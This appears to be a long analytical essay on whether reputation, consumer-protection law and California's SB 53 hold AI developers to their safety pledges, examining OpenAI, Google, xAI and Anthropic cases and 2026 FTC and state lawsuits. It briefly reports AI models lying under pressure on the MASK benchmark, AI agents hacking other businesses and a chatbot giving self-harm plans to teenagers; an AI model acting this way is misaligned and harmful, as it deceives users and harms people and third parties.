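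The effects seem smaller or less consistent in broader samples. In a study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, share prices fell after the failures, and they fell further at small firms than at large ones. Accuracy failures led to the largest falls, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order roughly fits the contrast between fraud and pollution, since an inaccurate product harms the customer directly while an unfair one often harms somebody else. News of biased AI at ten large US technology companies was not followed by any consistent abnormal return.

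It is also hard to find a clean benchmark for an AI company. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economic consultancy Brattle, gives the example of bad news at the chipmaker Intel that raised the share price of its rival AMD. A researcher who compares Intel with an index that includes AMD will overstate Intel's loss. An AI accident could instead frighten investors away from every developer, which would lower the whole index and make the responsible company's loss look smaller than it was. The banking study found a small spillover of this kind, with the wider financial industry losing 0.13% over three days.

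Losses are also harder to detect in the share price of a large company. Suppose the developer in the invented example belonged to a group worth $3 trillion. A loss of $4 billion, the point at which skipping the tests stops being profitable, would reduce the group's value by 0.13%, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's price changes. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in the years these studies cover, so researchers could not measure their losses this way. Anthropic's share offering should eventually give researchers a more direct test.

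## When has criticism alone changed what a developer did?

A developer may give in to its critics even if they never affect its share price. In May 2024, just after the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued that companies could break voluntary pledges "without serious repercussions". A reader replied that this was too simple, because a company that abandons a pledge looks untrustworthy to the public, regulators and its own employees. The reader added that large organisations find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures they have set up.

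Seven episodes since 2024 give some idea of who was right. In each, the pressure came from journalists, watchdogs, legislators or former staff, and no accident or lawsuit prompted it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that this restriction existed. According to the passage Willison (2024) reproduces, anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people this was probably worth millions of dollars.

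OpenAI had made no safety commitment that ruled out these terms. The closest thing to a promise was the equity, which employees had reason to think was theirs. But the terms mattered for safety because they gave former employees, who were best placed to notice a skipped test, a strong reason to keep quiet after they left.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon apologised in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published a second story with documents that carried Altman's signature and gave the company broad power over employees' equity.

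On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also freeing "a majority" of them from the ban on criticism. Outsiders could not easily tell who was still bound, because the old terms barred those people from saying so. The assurance about equity had no expiry date, so it should still hold.

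### The 20% computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models.

The team never got anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to half a dozen insiders who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. It received a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for more. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, put the team's share at 1–2%.

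Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20% that OpenAI pledged. One insider said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, though it could have argued that it had until July 2027 to deliver, or that chips used by other safety researchers counted.

By the time Kahn's story appeared, OpenAI had dissolved the team that was meant to receive the chips and folded its work into other research, as Goldman (2024) reported. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned the week before the story, and Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled to get compute. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said that the company would concentrate on testing the models it was developing. According to Kahn, their reply did not mention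 the missing chips.

Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their vested equity, so OpenAI's exit terms had made this broken pledge harder to expose. OpenAI did not withdraw its threat to their equity until two days after his story.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It had promised such reports at the White House in 2023, in a G7 code of conduct that October, and again in Seoul. Nolan and Kahn asked Google about the missing report for their article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). On 2 April a spokesperson told them that it was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published it.

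Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. It had called the first release a preview and said the full report would come with the final version. Critics replied that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, asked the company to define deployment as public access, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which outside bodies tested each model and when. Volunteers for PauseAI UK, a campaign group, had emailed their own MPs to ask for signatures. The list has since grown to 63 and also includes peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

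The letter can't have prompted the model card or the report, because both were already published. It may have prompted one smaller concession. In April, Google did not answer journalists who asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. After the letter, a spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, that the institute and other outside testers had checked Google's models and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The statement gave no dates for the tests, and Google insisted that it was keeping its commitments.

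### xAI's framework

xAI had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the French summit. On 10 February 2025, as the summit opened, it released only a draft. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) applied to future models "not currently in development", and most of its limits were placeholders. On a test of practical virology skills, for instance, the threshold was "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI promised an updated version within three months.

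Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) named xAI, along with Meta and Mistral, among the companies that had not fully kept the Seoul promise. xAI's own three-month deadline passed in May. In July it released its new flagship model without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, six months after the Seoul deadline and more than three months after its own. It published its first model card at about the same time.

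Unlike the draft, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two firm numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict what it believes under pressure from a user or operator. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger of a model secretly pursuing its own goals, and that a 50% limit would be far too high even if the test were relevant.

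He also found that Grok 4 would still describe how to make the nerve agent sarin a week after xAI claimed to have safeguards in place. A week later, the model refused. His complaint may have prompted the fix, but xAI never replied to him.

About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. Stein-Perlman spotted this too, and The Information reported it in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding, but the sentence that sets the limit makes no exception for coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

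xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company rewrote that December to comply with SB 53, kept both limits. The June 2026 version from xAI has neither. It commits the company to release a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and xAI makes that determination itself. It gives no reason for dropping the numbers. Stein-Perlman could catch Grok Code Fast 1 by comparing two figures, but nobody could catch a model breaking the new rule that way.

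### Google and Anthropic in 2026

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked where the evaluations were.

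Gallagher gives the watchdog's account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

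If she is right, the public used a new frontier model for seven days without a report on it. That is better than the three-week wait in 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's card came out with the model. But the card was probably coming anyway, and the Midas Project doesn't appear to have obtained the results of the additional tests.

Also in February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training and announced the change itself. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, defended the change. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could force Anthropic to slow down while its rivals kept going. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make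 unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Critics objected, but Anthropic had not restored the pledge when the Future of Life Institute graded it in July.

The Midas Project also criticised OpenAI that month over safeguards for a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. But it accused the company of breaking California law, so the case is a poor test of what criticism alone can do.

### Why did some of the criticism work?

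| Developer and promise | Who exposed the lapse | Time to a concrete response | What changed | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff keep the equity they have earned (2024) | Vox | 6 days | Most former staff free to criticise; no cancelling of vested equity | Assurance has no end date |
| OpenAI: 20% of compute for Superalignment (2023–2024) | Insiders, through the press | None | Nothing | Team gone, its work folded into other research |
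| Google: safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Journalists, then parliamentarians | 3 weeks from release for a short card, 3 months for a full report | Both documents published; later, confirmation of outside testing | Gemini 3.1 Pro had a card at release |
| xAI: safety framework by February 2025 | Watchdogs | 6 months | Framework and first model card | Framework revised twice since |
| xAI: no release of models that lie half the time or more on MASK (2025) | AI Lab Watch | None | Nothing; xAI said the limit did not apply | Limit gone from the June 2026 framework |
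| Google: new evaluations for Deep Think (2026) | The Midas Project | 1 week | Card for a related model | Google says it did enough testing |
| Anthropic: pause training if it can't make a model safe (2026) | Anthropic itself | None | Nothing | Public goals instead of a pledge |

How much a developer had to give up seems to explain most of this pattern. Wherever something changed, the developer only had to produce a letter or a document. OpenAI gave up a power that, by Altman's account, it had never used. Google says it had already run its tests, so it only had to write them up. By contrast, giving Superalignment its 20% would have taken scarce chips away from products, and enforcing the MASK limit would have kept a finished model off the market. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused training.

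OpenAI's two cases are the best evidence that a developer's response to criticism depends on what the fix costs, because they were otherwise so similar. The stories broke within days of each other, involved the same executives, and embarrassed the company in front of its own staff. OpenAI fixed the cheaper problem within a week but did not fix the other.

A specific promise helps critics prove a breach, but it doesn't make the breach any easier for the company to repair. Everyone could see that xAI had missed its deadline, whereas OpenAI's 20% promise left room for argument. The MASK limit was probably the most specific of the seven promises, yet critics got nothing. xAI first found an exception and later deleted the number. Being held to a precise promise may also give a company a reason to write a vaguer one next time.

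The effect of a story also depends on who sees the company embarrassed. Every OpenAI employee expected to leave one day, so the exit terms threatened the savings of people the company needed to keep. OpenAI told both current and former staff about the change. The compute pledge, by contrast, directly affected a team of about 25 whose leaders had already left. There is no sign in any of the seven cases that customers put pressure on the company. Some critics have since turned to investors. In a 2026 letter reported by WIRED, former OpenAI staff and several nonprofits argued that xAI's safety record could complicate the share offering of its owner, SpaceX.

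The threat of law had mixed effects. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan and Kahn in April 2025 that lawmakers would have to impose transparency rules if developers kept falling short. The British parliamentarians asked Google for commitments without threatening a bill. California passed a law, and xAI rewrote its framework to comply. Gallagher complains that Anthropic responded to the same law with a separate compliance document, much thinner than its voluntary policy. A credible threat of law seems to get companies to publish something, but it may also discourage them from including promises they could break.

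Even in the apparent successes, criticism may have had less influence than the timing suggests. Companies usually deny that criticism made them act, and sometimes their denial is plausible. Google had said its report was coming before Nolan and Kahn published their story, and xAI had promised an update before anyone complained about the draft. OpenAI's reversal is the most convincing example of criticism working, because the company had shown no public sign that it would change the terms, and its chief executive admitted that they were wrong.

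There are also only seven cases, and we know about them because somebody publicised them. The sample would miss a developer that quietly fixed a problem after a private complaint, or one that ignored a complaint no journalist picked up. It therefore can't show how often criticism works, but it suggests that critics are more likely to succeed when they ask for a missing document than when they ask a company to give up chips or delay a product.

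## When does a broken safety promise become unlawful deception?

Journalists can embarrass a developer into publishing a document, but public authorities can demand its internal records and ask a court to order it to change its practices or pay money. In the United States, the broadest law they can use is the federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The states have similar laws.

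Florida sued OpenAI under its version of the law in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether any of these companies deceived anyone.

### The elements of deception

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim, omission or conduct was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what those consumers chose or did. The FTC (1983) explained this test in its Policy Statement on Deception, from which two commissioners dissented, and the FTC (2016) repeated it in a later enforcement statement.

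The claim can be express or implied, and the FTC doesn't need to find a customer who believed it. Omissions are harder to challenge. An omission is misleading if customers needed the missing information to understand a claim correctly, but not merely because they would have found it useful. Releasing a model without a system card is therefore probably not deceptive by itself, but advertising the model as thoroughly tested without disclosing that it failed a test may well be.

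Consumers also have to interpret the claim sensibly. In a 1963 case, the FTC remarked that a baker who makes "Danish pastry" in America does not deceive the few people who may think it all comes from Denmark. The FTC takes the audience into account, judging an advertisement aimed at children by its effect on an ordinary child and one aimed at doctors by what doctors know. It would presumably judge a system card by how engineers and corporate buyers understand it, since they are the customers most likely to read one.

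If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. This could matter a lot for AI pledges, because many are ambiguous. The unclear wording of OpenAI's 20% computing pledge, for instance, made it hard for critics to prove a breach, but would be a weaker defence against the FTC. A company also can't rely on small print, because the FTC looks at the overall impression and accepts that many people read only the headline.

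The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that companies don't pay to advertise things their customers don't care about. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety. In an outline of the law, Fair (2019) notes that the FTC need not prove that anyone was harmed, because showing that a claim is material also shows that injury is likely.

### Praise, opinions and checkable claims

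The FTC generally ignores puffery, the exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. It also tends not to challenge honest opinions if consumers understand whose opinion they are getting and how much weight to give it. But an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't hold it, misstates the basis for it, or words it so that people reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

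Praise can be hard to distinguish from a factual claim. The seller of a television antenna once argued that calling it an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC agreed that people use the word "miracle" loosely, but found that here it reinforced the seller's other, grossly exaggerated claims that the antenna was better than its rivals.

The FTC is also slower to sue over products that are inexpensive, frequently bought and easy to judge, because a seller who needs repeat business has little reason to lie about them. This supports leniency toward claims about a chatbot's usefulness, since users soon find out whether it writes decent emails. The case for leniency is much weaker for safety claims, because users can't tell whether the chatbot would help someone make a pathogen or whether the developer ran the tests it described.

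### Applying the test to three promises

**"Safety is our priority"** is close to puffery, and a company could defend it by pointing to almost any spending on safety. The most likely way to challenge it is to show that the company's leaders didn't believe it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote to the board that the company put product and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and alignment and safety third. Florida quotes his email in its suit. One unhappy executive's email doesn't prove what the other leaders thought, but it is the sort of evidence an investigator would want to find.

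If a developer says "We test every model for X before release," one untested release would make the claim false. Because it is an express claim about safety, the FTC would presume that it matters to customers. Cases where a company ran the tests badly are harder. Florida, for example, alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o when the model needed months of testing. A customer who reads "we test" may reasonably assume that the tests were adequate, but that is an implied claim, and the FTC might need a consumer survey or similar evidence to show that people understand the words that way.

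A promise such as "We will pause training if Y" is false when made only if the company doesn't mean it or already knows that it can't comply. The FTC lists "failure to perform promised services" among deceptive practices, but customers don't pay for a pause in training as they would for a repair. The company also can't break the pledge until Y happens. If Y happens and the company keeps training with the pledge still on its website, the pledge misleads anyone who relies on it from then on, and the deception case becomes much stronger.

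Anthropic openly withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026, so customers who signed up later had no reason to rely on it. Earlier customers would have to argue that the pledge had influenced their choice. Consumer law therefore gives developers a good reason to withdraw a promise before breaking it, but little reason to keep it.

### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if the company did not lie. In its 1980 policy statement, the FTC set three conditions: the injury to consumers must be substantial, benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it, and consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. Congress wrote these conditions into law in 1994.

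The first condition excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms", but a footnote adds that an injury can be substantial if it "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". The exclusion therefore does not necessarily rule out a case about catastrophic AI risk. The FTC gave the example of a company that distributed free razor blades in a way that could have put them in the hands of small children. The danger to the children was enough, although they had bought nothing, and the company agreed to a settlement.

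A developer that skips safety tests might be open to a similar charge. The FTC mentions sellers who "withhold or fail to generate critical price or performance data", leaving buyers unable to compare products properly. A developer that doesn't test for dangerous capabilities arguably fits that description. It would reply that its model benefits millions of people, and the FTC would have to weigh those benefits. The FTC would also have to consider the burdens of any remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate.

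The FTC might decide that AI catastrophes are outside its expertise. It once refused to require fuller disclosure of the propellants in aerosol cans because scientific and legislative bodies that knew more about fluorocarbons were already studying them. It could defer to more expert bodies on biological weapons for the same reason. It would have more trouble doing so if an AI agent broke into a customer's accounts, because that is much closer to the data-security problems consumer agencies already handle.

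### The FTC investigation

The FTC first looked into OpenAI in 2023, during the Biden administration. In a 20-page letter, it asked how the company handled personal data and developed its models, according to The Indian Express. The agency doesn't appear to have announced charges, a settlement or a decision to close the inquiry.

The 2026 investigation covers more companies. A person with knowledge of the investigation told the newspaper that the FTC would look for unfair and deceptive practices, and would probably examine harm to consumers from AI systems that escape their developers' control. The person also said the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September but gave no details, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

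On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that requires a company to hand over information but does not accuse it of anything. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. A spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News the next day. The FTC asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios source as saying that the FTC also planned to question both companies' top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later.

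The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is at least considering a deception case. To build one, it would compare what the companies told customers with what they knew about their own safeguards. If the companies comply fully, the FTC will know far more about whether they kept their promises than any group that grades them.

By late October, in the most recent step to become public, the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at several other unnamed AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. The FTC does not appear to have accused any of them of breaking the law.

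### Florida's suit

Florida became the first state to sue when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a case against OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. His claims are for deceptive and unfair practices, public nuisance, negligence and product liability. He had already opened a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

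Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI opens with a screenshot of the company's parental controls page, which carries the words "Built with safety in mind", News From The States reports. The state responds, "Not so." Uthmeier also quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", its claim that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin" on certain data science tasks, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". He objects that OpenAI's advertisements present ChatGPT as suitable for teenagers and helpful in managing users' health without disclosing that it makes mistakes.

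The claim about data science is the easiest of these to check, but it has nothing to do with safety. "Core to our mission" is hard to disprove for the same reason as "safety is our priority". Altman's line about experts sounds like puffery, although a court might decide that it isn't, as the FTC did with the claim that an antenna was miraculous.

Florida probably has a stronger case on teenagers, because it can compare OpenAI's assurances to parents with what ChatGPT did. The state cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, who posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury.

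Florida's complaint also includes OpenAI's broken or neglected pledges, but mostly as background. Florida repeats the allegation that Superalignment got far less computing power than OpenAI had promised, and adds that most of it was on the company's oldest and worst chips. It also alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out a day before a competing Google release and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for tests. Florida uses these allegations to argue that OpenAI knew about the dangers and put profit first.

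The unfairness count lists ten practices, including failing to warn users and offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing". It does not list breaking the computing pledge, so Florida could win on that count without the court deciding whether OpenAI had a legal duty to keep such a pledge.

Florida defines unfair practices more broadly than the FTC does. Its definition can cover conduct that offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous". The FTC stopped relying on those terms in 1980 because truly unethical conduct almost always injured consumers or violated public policy as well. A Florida judge may therefore be able to consider OpenAI's motives more directly than a federal judge could in an FTC case.

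Florida wants damages, an order forcing OpenAI to give up profits, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If the court counted each misled user as a violation, and there were one million of them, the maximum would be $10 billion. It would be far lower if the court counted each advertisement once.

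Florida also wants an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI change its conduct. The state wants to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

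OpenAI replied that it had "put in place industry-leading protections and policies" (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*). It has denied that its products are connected to the allegations about the Florida State University shooting.

### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts. In August, Iowa had led a group of 15 states that demanded answers from the company about the Hugging Face incident. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said of federal legislation that "we are not going to hold our breath", according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

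The suits differ in detail, but Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) identify a common allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. The states say the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance. Nebraska relies partly on a state law about the design of online services for children.

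Some of the allegations are more closely related to safety frameworks. The states contend that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026). They also blame the company for AI agents that hacked into other businesses. Idaho alleged "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which will be much harder to prove than a false statement about parental controls.

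All eight states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, they also want courts to stop the company from making misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety, and some want it to delete personal information it allegedly took unlawfully from minors. Arkansas goes furthest by seeking to restrict OpenAI's testing of advanced AI and its development of self-improving models until the company has more safeguards in place, TheWrap reports.

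OpenAI could obey an order against misleading claims by rewriting its advertisements, without changing how safe ChatGPT is. It might also say less about safety in general. The order Arkansas wants would change what the company builds, but to grant it, a court would have to accept that a consumer protection case about ChatGPT justifies control over models that consumers have never used.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving protections such as parental controls and reminders to take a break. OpenAI also offered to work with the states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry. All the incidents in the suits may predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August. That would weaken the case for new safeguards for teenagers, but it would not change whether the company's earlier marketing was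 true. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

The states can take encouragement from Meta's agreement in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. A loss that large could deter a developer from skipping a safety measure. But the Meta case was about harm to young people who used its products, so it is a weak guide to how a court would treat a broken promise to test a model for biological weapons risks.

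### How far can consumer law reach?

The test for deception concerns consumers' choices, so it does little for people harmed by a product they didn't choose to use. Suppose a developer falsely claims to have tested a model for biological risks, and someone then uses the model in an attack. The victims may never have heard of the developer. The FTC could still sue because the claim was likely to mislead customers, but the case would be about the customers' decision to buy rather than the harm to the victims.

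Unfairness law may reach a little further. Florida argues that neither consumers nor "innocent bystanders" could reasonably avoid the harms ChatGPT causes, and the FTC's razor blade case offers some support for counting harm to people who bought nothing. But the FTC's statement refers throughout to injury to consumers, and OpenAI will probably argue that a bystander, or a company like Hugging Face, is not a consumer of ChatGPT. The states' public nuisance claims, by contrast, don't depend on a sale.

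The FTC could also struggle to prove that people relied on a pledge, although it doesn't have to produce anyone who did. Few ChatGPT users have read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could argue that a promise in it had no effect on what ordinary people bought, despite the presumption that safety claims matter. The FTC would do better with business customers, who may ask about safeguards before they sign a contract. It could also strengthen its case by showing that a product with the promised safety feature costs more than a comparable one without it.

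The FTC is also limited to regulating commercial speech. An advertisement plainly qualifies, but a developer could argue that its safety framework is a policy document, or that an executive's essay about pausing AI is part of public debate. The first argument would be weaker if the developer's sales staff sent the framework to potential customers. California has a simpler route with the largest developers, because SB 53 requires them to follow their frameworks whether or not anyone was misled.

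Authorities also choose whom to pursue, and they may not pursue the most serious broken promises. All nine of these suits are against OpenAI. That is easy to justify as consumer protection, since the states say ChatGPT has nearly half the American chatbot market and most of their evidence concerns its users. But the suits do not address one of the clearest breaches of a published safety limit, xAI's release of a coding model that far exceeded the company's own limit on lying.

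Money may also influence which companies states sue. Florida's legal team includes three lawyers from a private firm, Keller Postman, and at least six states had previously hired outside firms to sue technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. If a firm's fee depends on what the state recovers, the firm has reason to prefer suing a rich company with many users over a smaller one with a worse safety record.

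The concern at the FTC is political influence. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has aligned the agency with President Trump's priorities, and Trump has promised to "only encourage AI". Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force and attended the 29 September meeting where AI executives signed new voluntary safety pledges. The FTC confirmed its investigation the next day.

None of this shows that the FTC is treating any company unfairly. It has sent demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and under Ferguson it has continued cases against Meta and Amazon. But a developer deciding whether to skip a test has to guess how the FTC will respond when the lapse becomes known, and a developer on good terms with the White House might reasonably worry less.

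## Which US state laws bind developers to their own safety frameworks?

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, lets the state seek a civil penalty from a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 with several of its 2026 releases. OpenAI denies this, and no penalty under the law appears to have become public.

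### Who must comply with SB 53, and how?

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties and all of its civil penalties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up below that revenue threshold still has to report serious accidents, but California can't fine it under the act for failing to.

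The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Most of what Florida and the other states allege against OpenAI, such as harmful advice to teenagers, falls outside this definition.

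A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of third-party evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The act does not set a threshold or name a test, so in effect the state punishes a company for departing from rules the company wrote itself.

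If a developer writes in its framework that it will test every new model for the ability to help someone make a pathogen, skipping the test now breaks the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless and no customer ever read the framework. Before 2026, skipping it broke only a voluntary commitment. A developer that wrote only that it "considers biological risks as appropriate" could skip the same test and probably face no penalty.

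Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model no later than the day they release it. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. A delay like Google's with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would now probably be a violation. Calling the release a preview might not avoid this, because the act exempts early access only if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

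### False statements, accidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Unlike the federal law on deception, these bans apply whether or not the claim mattered to consumers' choices. They exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

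This ban also covers some promises outside the legal framework. If a company falsely claimed to have run the tests described in a voluntary policy, California could argue that it had misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

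The act exempts these reports from California's public records law, so journalists and watchdogs can't obtain them. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names. The state may therefore learn of failures that the public never hears about, which would leave customers and investors unable to penalise the companies responsible.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, or make them sign a contract that prevents such a disclosure. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to, for example, their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them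 anyway.

These protections would have limited the agreements that OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign, but they don't cover conversations with reporters. The insiders who told Kahn about Superalignment's missing computing power would have had to complain to the authorities to be protected. Even then, the shortage might not have counted as a "specific and substantial danger" or a violation of the company's framework.

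### How much does a violation cost?

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined.

In the earlier invented example, a developer gained $1.2 billion by releasing a model a month early without the tests it had promised. If California were certain to catch the lapse and treated it as one violation, the penalty would be at most 1/1,200 of that gain. If the chance of catching it were 0.3, the state would need to prove 4,000 violations, each penalized at the maximum, for the penalties alone to meet the deterrence condition.

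SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a court counted each day as a separate violation, a year of non-compliance would still cost at most $365 million. Florida's cap is only $10,000 per violation, but Florida can try to count each misled user as a separate violation. Under SB 53, a violation is typically a missing document, a false statement or a skipped procedure, and it isn't obvious that having more users would increase the number of violations.

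An SB 53 penalty alone therefore won't deter a developer with that much to gain, but a finding against the developer might also cause other losses. The act leaves other laws in place, so states could use the same framework and transparency reports as evidence in a consumer protection case, where the sums can be far larger.

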